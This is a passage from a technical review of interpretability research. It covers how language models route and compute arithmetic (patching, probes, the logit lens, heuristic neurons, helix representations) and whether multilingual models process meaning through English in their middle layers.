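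The last part of the computation may still be common to all these formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a small set of MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python. When the model solved a sum in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may contain the answer, so this does not show that the failing format would normally compute it the same way. The study also did not test how the operands reach the last position. The results are consistent with the formats sharing a final computation but supplying its inputs by different routes.

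The narrow window is also less clear in older models. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J show no sharp boundary between too few waiting layers and too many, and performance suffers with more than about 11. Mamidanna and colleagues settled on nine waiting layers for both models, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia (0.31 to 0.50) and eight in GPT-J (0.36 to 0.61). The GPT-J transfer layers overlap with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues found.

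Even with these wider windows, faithfulness on the four two-operand tasks was only 0.44 to 0.79. Multiplication scored highest in both models, but Pythia gets only 13% of the products right and GPT-J 32%, so this result comes from the few products they answer correctly, which are probably the easy ones.

### Can wait and does wait

The All-for-One subgraph shows that Llama-3-8B *can* leave its operands uncombined for 15 layers and still add them. The intact model may still start combining them earlier. For instance, it could compute A + B at the token "B" and then leave the result unused or compute it again later. High faithfulness cannot rule this out, because averaging away redundant work leaves the answer unchanged.

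"Waiting" is also a misleading name for what the early layers do. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of making tokens wait, including one that let each token attend only to itself and the opening marker. All four scored zero. Tokens must therefore exchange some information in the early layers, such as the fact that the prompt is an addition, even if they don't need to exchange the operands' values.

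Experiments on the intact model give better evidence about what it does. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 hurt performance on all but two. So the full model does use the window of layers that the subgraph needs.

Layer 13 also mattered for A − B + C and A − B − C, yet the subgraph scores 0.995 on A − B − C with layer 13 as one of its waiting layers. This may be because layer 13 brings in the operators. Blocking attention removes that information, but averaging keeps it because all the averaged prompts have the same operators. Mamidanna and colleagues do not resolve the question.

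Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched the whole residual stream of the intact Llama-3-8B between pairs of three-digit additions. Up to about layer 15, replacing the stream at the last position never transferred the other prompt's answer, while replacing it at all the other positions transferred the answer about 99% of the time. One layer later the pattern reversed completely. Setting all attention outputs to zero after the boundary left at least 99.9% of the correct answers intact, but starting one layer sooner destroyed nearly all of them. (The paper's text and table disagree by one layer, and it counts layers from 1 in some places and from 0 in others, so the boundary is accurate to about 0.03 of the depth.)

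When Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to single heads, however, two late attention heads (head 3 of layer 26 and head 18 of layer 28) consistently favoured the right number. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that, on A + B + C, removing either of two heads with the same labels left accuracy at 100%, so the model does not depend on either one alone.

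Yan's result is good evidence that the last position waits for the operands. It is weaker evidence that the operand tokens wait, because replacing all the other positions at once would also transfer any partial sum stored there. For two operands, the effect map of Stolfo and colleagues shows large result-specific effects only at the last position, which suggests that partial work at the other positions doesn't matter. For three operands, the subgraph shows only that the model doesn't need a partial sum at "B".

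The window can also be wider when an operand is not a number. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They trained a method to find the small part of the last position's stream that holds each input, and swapped only that part between prompts. The number arrived at layer 15 (0.50), but they could not cleanly swap the month until just before the MLP of layer 18 (0.59). That MLP then combined the two, as it did for ordinary sums, so the addition happened at the same depth in both tasks even though the last operand could arrive later. When they patched the outcome of the August question into a plain addition, the model answered 14, which is six plus eight, August's number. The model therefore appears to add ordinary numbers first and convert the sum to a month later.

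### What a window at half depth means for the stages

In the Llama models, operands reach the last position at a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.53, which is where the four-stage scheme changes from feature engineering to prediction ensembling. This may not be a coincidence, because the last position cannot favour one number over another until it has the operands, so predictions there could not start to settle earlier. But Lad and colleagues measured the change on ordinary text, and the arrival depth varies between model families, from about 0.31 in Pythia to 0.69 in Gemma. If moving information to the last position caused the change, predictions should start settling later in Gemma than in Llama on the same text. Lad and colleagues did not include Gemma among their sixteen models.

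The window also falls in the compression phase of the three-stage scheme, as the S-inhibition step did in name completion. Only about five of the 64 heads in these layers matter for the sum, so here too a few heads can move information while most mix little. Some of these five also attend mostly to the opening marker.

The table applies the three tests to addition in Llama-3-8B.

| Step | Token position | Relative depth | Stage by depth | Stage by function |
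|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preparation, without combining operands | All | Up to 0.47 | Detokenization, then feature engineering | Feature engineering, loosely |
| Operand routing | Last | 0.50–0.53 | Border of feature engineering and prediction ensembling | None |
| Result computation | Last | 0.50–0.78 | Prediction ensembling | Feature engineering, with some ensembling |

The early layers' preparation of the operands is hard to classify by function. Llama-3-8B tokenizes every number up to 999 as a single token, so these layers have no word pieces to join. If the subgraph is accurate, whatever they compute about a number also can't depend on the other operands. The proposed sequence has no stage for operand routing, just as it has none for the S-inhibition heads in name completion or relation transfer in recall.

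Result computation could count as either feature engineering or prediction ensembling. The digit circuits look like an ensemble, because each favours numbers with one particular digit and only the right answer has all three digits. However, the same-sum control shows that late MLPs produce something the last position did not have before. Lad and colleagues describe prediction ensembling as turning existing features into predictions, so feature engineering seems the better label. The sum also becomes readable with the logit lens only late in this step, which fits that label. As feature engineering, the step clearly fails the depth test, because it continues until 0.78 and that stage should end at about 0.5. It would pass if labelled prediction ensembling, but that stage would then have to include the calculation as well.

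In GPT-J, the most influential MLPs on factual questions were in the early layers at the subject's tokens, while on sums they also included MLPs about 0.7 of the way through the model at the last position. If adding a fact about a subject and computing a sum are the same kind of step, the model performs that step at clearly different depths in the two tasks, which contradicts the strictest reading of "universal". One could defend shared boundaries by treating lookup and calculation as different functions, but the scheme does not distinguish them.

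Much of the order is again forced, because the last position cannot add numbers it has not received or predict the sum before computing it. But a model can compute either before or after routing. GPT-J mostly computes at the subject's token and then routes when it recalls a fact, but routes first when it adds. The four-stage scheme has no stage for routing, so it fits both orders and could not have predicted which task would use which.

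## Probe, lens and neuron evidence from arithmetic

Patching showed that Llama models move the operands of a sum to the last token position about halfway through the layers and that later MLPs produce the answer, but it gave little detail about how. Researchers have used probes, the logit lens and studies of single neurons to find out what those MLPs write. The three methods locate the same sum at quite different depths.

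### Four steps from probes and the lens

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the 32-layer model in many of the patching studies. Yan gave it prompts such as "Calculate: 36+59 = " and trained a separate linear probe on each layer's stream at the last position. The account has four steps:

1. **Form of the problem.** The probe had to tell whether the larger number came first, the smaller came first, or the two were equal. Probes trained on two-digit sums were nearly 100% accurate on four-digit sums by layer 14 (relative depth 0.47).
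2. **Core operations.** Carries and the sum became readable between about layers 14 and 18. Accuracy for the sum rose sharply around layer 16 (0.53), and both were close to 100% at layer 19 (0.63).
3. **Digits of the result.** Probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits improved from the middle layers on, but were reliable only after layers 25 to 28 (0.81–0.91).
4. **Output.** On 1,000 problems, the logit lens first ranked the right answer top somewhere between layers 23 and 31 (0.75–1.00). Yan puts the peak at layer 28 in one place and at layer 30, with 45.4% of the problems, in another.

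Yan chose four kinds of thing to measure and found four steps, so the matching number of stages in Lad and colleagues' work is not evidence of a shared sequence. Yan notes that both methods are correlational.

The first step involves more than the form of the problem, because telling "59 + 36" from "36 + 59" requires comparing the operands. Some information about their relative size therefore seems to reach the last position before layer 15. In the patching experiments on the base model, replacing the whole stream at that position before layer 15 never changed the answer to the other prompt's. So the early layers may do more with the operands than "waiting" implies, but the answer doesn't seem to depend on the information that reaches the last position this early.

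The gap between the second and third steps may come from the probes. Yan trained the sum probes on narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509, where the sums differ only in their last digit. Decoding that digit was therefore enough, and it was possible by layer 19. The units-digit probe in the third step also decoded the last digit but became reliable several layers later. Its task was harder because it had to work for sums of any size, and it used 1,000 problems in total, compared with 4,000 for each narrow range. The model may not do anything new to the digits between layers 19 and 25.

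*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on the base model, Llama3-8B. The probes chose among 1,000 possible answers to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. They could extract the right answer with high accuracy only at the last position, starting at layer 16 (0.53). The first operand arrives at the last position in that same layer, so the answer becomes readable almost as soon as the position has both numbers.

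### Why a probe finds the sum before the lens does

A probe and the logit lens both score each candidate answer $n$ by multiplying the stream $x$ with a vector:

$$\text{probe: } w_n \cdot x \qquad\qquad \text{lens: } u_n \cdot x$$

The experimenter trains the probe's vector $w_{95}$ separately for each layer, so it can match that layer's format for the number 95. The lens uses the same vector at every layer, $u_{95}$, which is the row of the output matrix $W_U$ for the token "95" (ignoring normalisation). If a layer stores 95 along a direction nearly perpendicular to $u_{95}$, the probe can detect it, but the lens can't until later layers convert it to the output format.

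The lens test was also stricter, because the right token had to rank above more than 100,000 others, while Yan's sum probe only had to choose among ten sums. The model's internal state may already distinguish 505 from 506 when the lens still ranks the right number below many ordinary words.

A linear probe might also do the addition itself, but it would need very precise readings of both operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried adding numbers along the best-fitting line in GPT-J's representations. This gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while the model got more than 80% right. A linear probe also can't get the last digit of a sum just by adding readings of the operands' last digits, because the result wraps round at 10. Yan's narrow ranges therefore make it likely that the model, not the probe, had combined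 the operands by layer 19.

The sum probably exists in Llama-3-8B by a relative depth of about 0.6 and becomes an explicit prediction between 0.75 and 1. Someone using only the lens would place the addition in the last quarter of the network.

### Operands in the lens

The operands also appear late under the lens. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied it after every attention and MLP output of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, on prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". The first operand was the top-ranked token after at least one attention layer in 49% of prompts, at layer 21.4 on average, and the second in 45%, at layer 21.0. Neither operand appeared among the top predictions after any MLP.

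They also patched attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed in one operand or in the operator. The table compares the two methods, with layers counted from 1 as in the paper.

| Information | Lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Mean layers 21.0 and 21.4 (0.48–0.49) | Layers 12–19 (0.27–0.43) |
| Operator "+" | Layer 37 (0.84) | Large effect at layer 14 (0.32) |

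The lens depth for the operands is close to the patched depth in Llama models (0.50–0.53), but in GPT-NeoX it comes after the layers where patching has its effect, a range similar to the one in Pythia-6.9B (0.31–0.50). For the operator, the two methods differ by half the network's depth. The lens assigns "+" a probability of about 0.99 at layer 37, but swapping the operator at layer 14 already lowers the right answer's probability by more than 30 percentage points, so information about the operator must be present before layer 37.

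Baeumel and colleagues report that in 64% of cases only one operand ever ranked first. They infer that the model treats addition as a function, with one operand as its explicit argument and the other represented more implicitly. A simpler explanation is that the lens misses many operands. If the 64% is a share of all prompts, both operands appeared in only about 15%. The model solves 79% of the larger sums, and addition requires both operands, so the lens must then have missed at least one in most of the prompts that the model answered correctly.

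The result also appears late, at a depth that depends on the problem. On sums with numbers up to 99, the right answer emerged as early as layer 26 (0.59) and held the top rank from about layers 32 to 34 (0.73–0.77). On larger sums it emerged around layers 35 to 40 (0.80–0.91), though the numbers in the lens were already roughly the right size at layer 28 (0.64).

### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied what individual neurons do after the operands arrive. They first used patching to find a circuit for each operation in Llama3-8B. Three heads served all four operations. Two were the heads in layers 15 and 16 that bring in the operands, and the third, in layer 2 (0.09), attends to the operator. Cutting off all earlier attention into the tokens these heads read did not hurt the circuit, so it doesn't need any partial results computed at the operand tokens.

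Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20, spread from layer 2 to layer 22 (0.09–0.72). This may explain why the All-for-One subgraph, which allows transfer only in layers 15 and 16, gets so many products wrong.

Within the MLPs of layers 16 to 31, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the circuit to work. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands and found simple patterns. For example, a neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond to an even operand, to a result with a particular remainder, or to two equal operands. They call this collection a bag of heuristics, and distinguish two types:

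- A direct heuristic responds to both operands and raises the logits of matching results.
- An indirect heuristic responds to one operand and often writes a feature for later layers to use.

Of the important neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. The test was lenient, since a 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest prompts and the prompts that fit the rule was enough, and there were many rules to try. The knockouts are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, so the model still answered most of them correctly. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less.

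On sums the model got wrong, slightly more rules applied than on sums it got right, but the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. The errors seem to come from rules that contribute too little, not from missing rules.

### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same kind of arithmetic in terms of how a model represents numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they fitted the stream at a number $a$ with a line and four circles, which they call a generalized helix:

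$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^\top,\qquad T\in\{2,5,10,100\}$$

$C$ is a fitted matrix. Numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10, and even numbers share one point and odd numbers another on the circle with period 2. Patching in the fitted helix recovered most of the effect of patching in the real stream, and for addition it did better than a general-purpose compression (PCA) with the same number of dimensions. PCA did better on three of the other tasks, including division by 5, so the helix is not the whole representation.

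To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles. The identity for the cosine is:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 36 + 59, the angles $360° \times a/T$ give:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=2$ | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| $T=5$ | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| $T=10$ | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
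| $T=100$ | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if it were precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles rule out those errors.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 (0.36–0.54 of depth) bring the helices for both addends to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 (0.54–0.68) read them and write the helix for the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 (0.71–1.00) read that helix and raise the answer's logit. To separate the two groups of MLPs, they compared each MLP's total effect, measured by patching it and letting later layers respond, with its direct effect on the logits. MLPs 14 to 18 acted mostly through later components, while a larger share of the effect of MLPs 19 to 27 was direct.

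They did not isolate the identity above in the weights, so their account of how MLPs 14 to 18 combine the angles remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum fitted Llama's residual stream at the last position less well, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods. The helix and the heuristics are largely compatible, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is responding to one point on the circle with period 10.

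### 36 + 59 along two paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces this same sum in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units, called features, and mapped how features affect one another on a single prompt. The map for "calc: 36+59=" has two parallel paths.

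1. On the approximate path, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
2. On the last-digit path, a feature for "add something ending in 9" feeds one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That one works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

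The invented scores below show how the two paths could together produce 95. The approximate path gives higher scores to numbers close to 92, and the last-digit path adds 3 to the score of any number that ends in 5.

| Candidate | Approximate path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2.9 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 92 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 4.1 | 3 | 7.1 |
| 96 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 105 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.1 |

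The runner-up is off by exactly 10. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are also off by 10, in either direction.

Neither path uses the schoolbook method of writing down a 5 and carrying a 1. Yan's carry probes were close to 100% accurate by layer 19, but a carry is easy to infer from a finished sum. If the result ends in 5 and one operand ends in 6, there must have been a carry. Other evidence suggests that models don't rely on a separate carry step. A missed carry would make an answer 10 too low, but GPT-J makes this error no more often when the last digits add up to 10 or more. The digit-circuit swaps in LLaMA3-8B also mostly did not pass on a carry.

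The map of the two paths comes from the substitute model, which matches the real model's output only about half the time, according to a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey and colleagues checked one feature by intervening on the real model. In an academic citation where Claude had to predict the year 1995, they replaced the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the prediction changed to 1998. Their discussion of addition gives no layer numbers, so it can't be used for the depth test.

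### Computing an answer or promoting one

The MLPs just after the operands arrive provide the strongest evidence that late MLPs do more than turn existing features into predictions, the role that prediction ensembling gives them. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 read 36 and 59 and write 95, which was not in the stream before. Sometimes the number such MLPs write isn't a candidate answer. On the months task, layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B (0.59) produces 14 as an intermediate step toward "February". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of that work by Feucht and colleagues, describes the layer as a general addition module that solves a smaller sum for each circle in parallel. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly uses 4 + 5 as an intermediate step in "(4 + 5) * 3". Lindsey and colleagues found that its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default but also feed the multiplication.

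The MLPs nearer the output fit prediction ensembling well. In GPT-J, about 700 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the answer, and 84% of them come after layer 18. Each tends to raise and lower the logits of numbers at regular intervals, so it supports many wrong answers along with the right one. Lad and colleagues' prediction neurons also favour a set of tokens, though the study measured how strongly and not at what intervals. The errors of 10 also fit this stage, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that GPT-J fails at carrying when it builds the sum and attribute these errors to the step that turns the sum into logits.

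For GPT-J, both descriptions seem right, but for different layers. Result computation has two parts: building the sum (depth 0.54–0.68) and promoting it (0.71–1.00). Building the sum functions as feature engineering, but it continues 0.18 past the depth where that stage should end. Promoting the sum matches ensembling in function but only roughly in depth, because ensembling should end at about 0.9.

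In Llama it is harder to separate computing the sum from reading it. The neuron in layer 24 that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading a sum that earlier layers wrote, or it could be computing the range from the operands, which are still in the residual stream. A plot of its activity against the two operands would look the same in both cases.

An experiment could test whether later MLPs only promote an existing sum or compute it again from the operands. It would run Llama-3-8B on "36 + 59 =" and, after layer 18, replace only the part of the last position's residual stream that holds the sum with the same part from "20 + 52 =". The stream would then hold the operands 36 and 59 with a sum of 72. The model should answer 72 if later MLPs only promote the existing sum, and 95 or a number between 72 and 95 if they compute it again. Repeating this after each layer would show where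 the answer stops depending on the operands. The experiment would fail if the model stored the operands and the sum along the same directions, so it would first need a check that overwriting the sum leaves the operands readable.

Feucht and colleagues came close to this on the months task. They changed the sum's circles at the output of layer 18, and the predicted month often changed with them. But they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. Even with a factor of 10, the change largely failed on "Three months after January", though it worked for most targets on "Seven months after January". Later layers adding the numbers again would have this effect, but so would a poor fit of the circles. Because the change was so large, it is also hard to say what the model would do with a sum of normal strength.

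## Lens evidence on the language used inside multilingual models

Prompts in languages other than English can also lead to an intermediate result before the final answer, as on the months task, where 14 came before "February". When a model is about to answer in Chinese, the logit lens often ranks the English word first in the middle layers. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) measured where in the network this happens and asked whether the model uses English as a pivot, translating into English and then out of it.

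### Reading a language off the lens

They studied Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%. The lens returns tokens, not languages, and some tokens, such as "an", are words in several languages. The experiment therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belongs to one language. There were three tasks:

- Translation: four word pairs show the pattern, then the model translates a fifth word.
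- Repetition: the layout is the same, but the model only copies the fifth word.
- Cloze: the model fills in the missing word in a short description.

For Chinese, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. They applied the lens at the last token position in every layer and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation. Many French, German and Russian words need several tokens, so they summed the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. They dropped words that begin with the same token as the English one, such as "photographier".

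They rejected the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final answer, so it could turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese prediction and hide the effect they were looking for.

### From "fleur" to 花

One translation prompt gives the Chinese for the French words "vertu", "siège", "neige" and "montagne", and then ends with "fleur" and an open quotation mark for the Chinese. The right answer is 花 (flower). In Llama-2-7B, intermediate layers rank "flower" first, and the final layer ranks 花 first. Averaged over many such prompts, the readings go through three phases:

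1. Neither word has noticeable probability. In the 70B model the entropy is about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of an even choice among all 32,000 tokens.
2. The English word rises sharply and entropy falls to 1–2 bits.
3. The Chinese word, which has been growing slowly, overtakes the English one and then spikes. Entropy rises slightly during the change.

The table gives the relative depth of each phase.

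| Model | Layers | Neither word | English word leads | Chinese word leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Up to 0.50 | 0.53–0.84 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | Up to 0.50 | 0.53–0.88 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | Up to 0.50 | 0.51–0.88 | 0.89–1.00 |

The paper gives the boundaries for the 70B model. The boundaries for the smaller models are rougher because they come from its description of a silent first half and a spike in the last five layers. The three sizes still agree closely, and Mistral-7B behaved the same way.

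The exception is repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English shrinks when a language has its own single-token words, as all the chosen Chinese words are. Their Estonian test counts against this, because only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet Estonian behaved most like Chinese on repetition. The detour may be weaker on repetition in most languages because copying doesn't require a word's meaning, but that doesn't explain the differences between languages.

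### English words, or concepts that lie near English

The English phase has two interpretations. On the English-pivot reading, the model translates "fleur" into "flower", works with the English word and translates the result into Chinese. On the concept-space reading, the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't specific to any language. The lens can only output words, so it shows the nearest ones, which are usually English because most of the training text was in English.

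The second reading requires only a slight tilt towards English, because the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. Suppose a middle layer gives "flower" a logit of 14, 花 a logit of 12 and every other token far less. The lens then gives "flower" a probability of $e^{14}/(e^{14}+e^{12}) \approx 88\%$. On a graph of probabilities, this would look like English dominance, although both words have high logits.

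To choose between the readings, Wendler and colleagues measured how much of the residual stream $h$ the output layer can use. Their token energy $E$ compares the stream's alignment with the output vectors $u_v$ (the rows of $W_U$) to the alignment of those vectors with each other, in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \cos^2(h,u_v)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{v,w}\cos^2(u_v,u_w)}$$

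In the 70B model, energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. If the middle layers held little besides an English word, energy should have jumped when "flower" appeared at half depth. It did not, so the researchers favour the concept-space reading, though they still call English a pivot in a semantic sense. The result doesn't rule out language in the rest of the stream, which could hold the French word or anything else that the output layer can't read.

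The lens may also exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same intermediate states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model that compares each state with clusters of states from texts in each language. On question-answering prompts in ten languages, the logit lens gave the most weight to English in the second half of the network, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question.

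All three methods have biases. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and the clusters are built from input texts, so a state may fall in the French cluster only because the prompt is French. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation. Causal tests are better suited to that question.

### Training data changes the latent language

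If the detour through English comes from the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change it. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three 13B models with 40 layers each. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English text. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

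Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, the study used 166 phrases that are written differently in the two languages, such as 原则 and 原則 ("principle"). Most of these phrases need several tokens, so a phrase's probability at a given layer is the product of the probabilities that the layer assigned to each token in turn. The table shows which language had the highest probability in the middle layers.

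| Model | Japanese answers | Chinese answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | Both, English higher | Both, English higher |
| LLM-jp | Mostly Japanese | More Japanese than English | More English than Japanese |

In LLM-jp, the latent language depends on both the training data and the answer's language. The model uses whichever of its two main languages is closer to the answer's language. Swallow follows this pattern less consistently. In translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was more prominent when the answer was French, which Zhong and colleagues could not explain.

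By their figures, Japanese makes up only about 4% of the text Swallow was trained on, including Llama-2's original two trillion tokens. Japanese still shows up clearly in the middle layers, so a language's overall share of the training text can't be the only factor, and what the model was trained on last may matter more.

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) ran the lens on Aya-23-8B in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*. The model's developers trained it on a more balanced mix of 23 languages. When it translated from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20 to 27 (relative depth 0.66–0.88), though English still had the highest probability. English was the most probable language until the final layers in Llama 3.1-8B, while Chinese dominated most layers in a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese.

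Trinley and colleagues infer that Aya draws on related languages instead of a single pivot. This example is weak evidence for that, because English was the source language and may appear only because it was in the prompt. The Japanese signal may also come partly from characters shared with Chinese, although the word list keeps such overlap low. Bayazit and colleagues avoided the problem with English by excluding it as a source or target language. They too found English less prominent in Aya-23-8B than in Llama-2-7B. It was less prominent still in Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model in which the target language also rose earlier.

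### Nouns and verbs more than grammar words

The answer to each of these prompts is one word, usually a noun. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and counted a word as routed through English if the lens showed its English equivalent. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because Dutch, French and German share some spellings with English ("water" in Dutch, for example), and such words could count either way.

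| Model | Training languages | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages route through English less often. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route through English more often, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and does so less, so size can't be the main cause.

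In general, English equivalents often appeared in the lens before nouns and verbs, but rarely before prepositions and articles in Llama and Aya. For example, given the start of a French sentence about a boat, Llama-3.1-70B produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil" after "water", "lake" and "sun" had appeared in the lens, but no English word appeared before "du" or "le". Part of this gap may come from the way English equivalents were counted, because "du" can mean "of the", "from the" or "some", and a search for its equivalent can easily miss it.

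Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the residual stream. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work equally well in a universal concept space. But English vectors would also work better if the concept space lay nearer English, as Wendler and colleagues propose. The result is therefore evidence against a fully neutral space, but it doesn't settle which of the two readings is right.

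### The three phases and the four stages

| Relative depth in Llama-2-70B | Lens at the last position | Four-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | Neither word | Detokenization, then feature engineering |
| 0.51–0.88 | English word | Prediction ensembling |
| 0.89–1.00 | Target-language word | Residual sharpening |

The scheme and Wendler and colleagues' phases share two boundaries, at about 0.5 and 0.9 of the model's depth. The scheme's first boundary, at about 0.2, has no counterpart because the lens gives no useful output there. Wendler and colleagues describe their first phase as joining word pieces and building larger units of meaning, which covers the work of the scheme's first two stages.

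The boundary at half depth may reflect a routing step, as it seems to in arithmetic, since the last position must first receive information about "fleur". *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses patching in Gemma-3-4B and finds that content arrives at around half depth.

The second phase only partly fits the prediction ensembling stage. Entropy falls in both, but prediction ensembling also reduces the distance from the final output. In the second phase, that distance probably stays large while the lens favours the English "flower" over the model's eventual answer, 花.

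Whether the late switch is a case of residual sharpening depends on how it happens. It would be if the last layers mainly suppressed the English word, as their many suppression neurons could do. It would not be if those layers mainly raised the Chinese word. With invented logits, and every other token again far lower, the two cases look the same in the lens:

| | "flower" | 花 | Probability of 花 |
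|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 14 | 12 | 12% |
| After, by suppression | 10 | 12 | 88% |
| After, by promotion | 14 | 16 | 88% |

The published curves show probabilities, so they can't separate the two. Other evidence suggests promotion plays a part. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that language-specific features sit mostly in early and late layers, and that replacing one language's late features with another's substantially raises the rank of words in the new language. In Aya-23-8B, neurons specific to particular mixtures of two languages also cluster in the last five layers.

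Zhong and colleagues found that a single vector can approximate the switch in Swallow. They averaged the change in the residual stream between layers 26 and 40 over 30 word pairs. Adding this average to the stream at layer 26 changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. This looks like a general shift of language rather than the removal of a particular wrong word. Repeating the measurement on prompts with English answers would show how much of the vector is related to language.

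In one of their examples, Llama-2 was asked in Japanese in which month the Japanese school year starts. Its middle layers favoured "nine", the American answer, and only later layers reached the correct "four". The later layers must have changed the content of the answer, not just its language, although a single question can't show how common this is.

The late language switch is therefore probably a separate step that shares layers with residual sharpening. Lad and colleagues found the signs of sharpening in GPT-2 and Pythia on mostly English text, which requires no language switch. The step is hardly necessary when LLM-jp answers in Japanese. It also isn't tied to the last tenth of the network, since patching by Qian and Scherrer places the choice of target language in Gemma-3-4B at a relative depth of about 0.7.

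The order of the phases is more informative here than in most circuits, because nothing forces an English word to appear before a Chinese one. But the four-stage scheme doesn't predict this order, and training data can change it. Direct logit attribution could show whether the model switches from English to Chinese by promoting the Chinese word or by suppressing the English one. It would measure what the last ten layers of Llama-2-70B add to the logits of "flower" and 花 on prompts that ask for Chinese and on otherwise identical prompts that ask for English.

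## Intervention evidence on multilingual processing

The logit lens showed three phases in Llama-2, but this observation can't establish that the last layers choose the language of the answer. Other researchers have tested this by switching off neurons, moving activations between prompts, swapping features, and retraining a few layers at a time. Most of this work tests whether early layers process the language of the prompt, middle layers use a representation shared across languages, and late layers turn the result into words of the required language.

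### Switching off neurons by block

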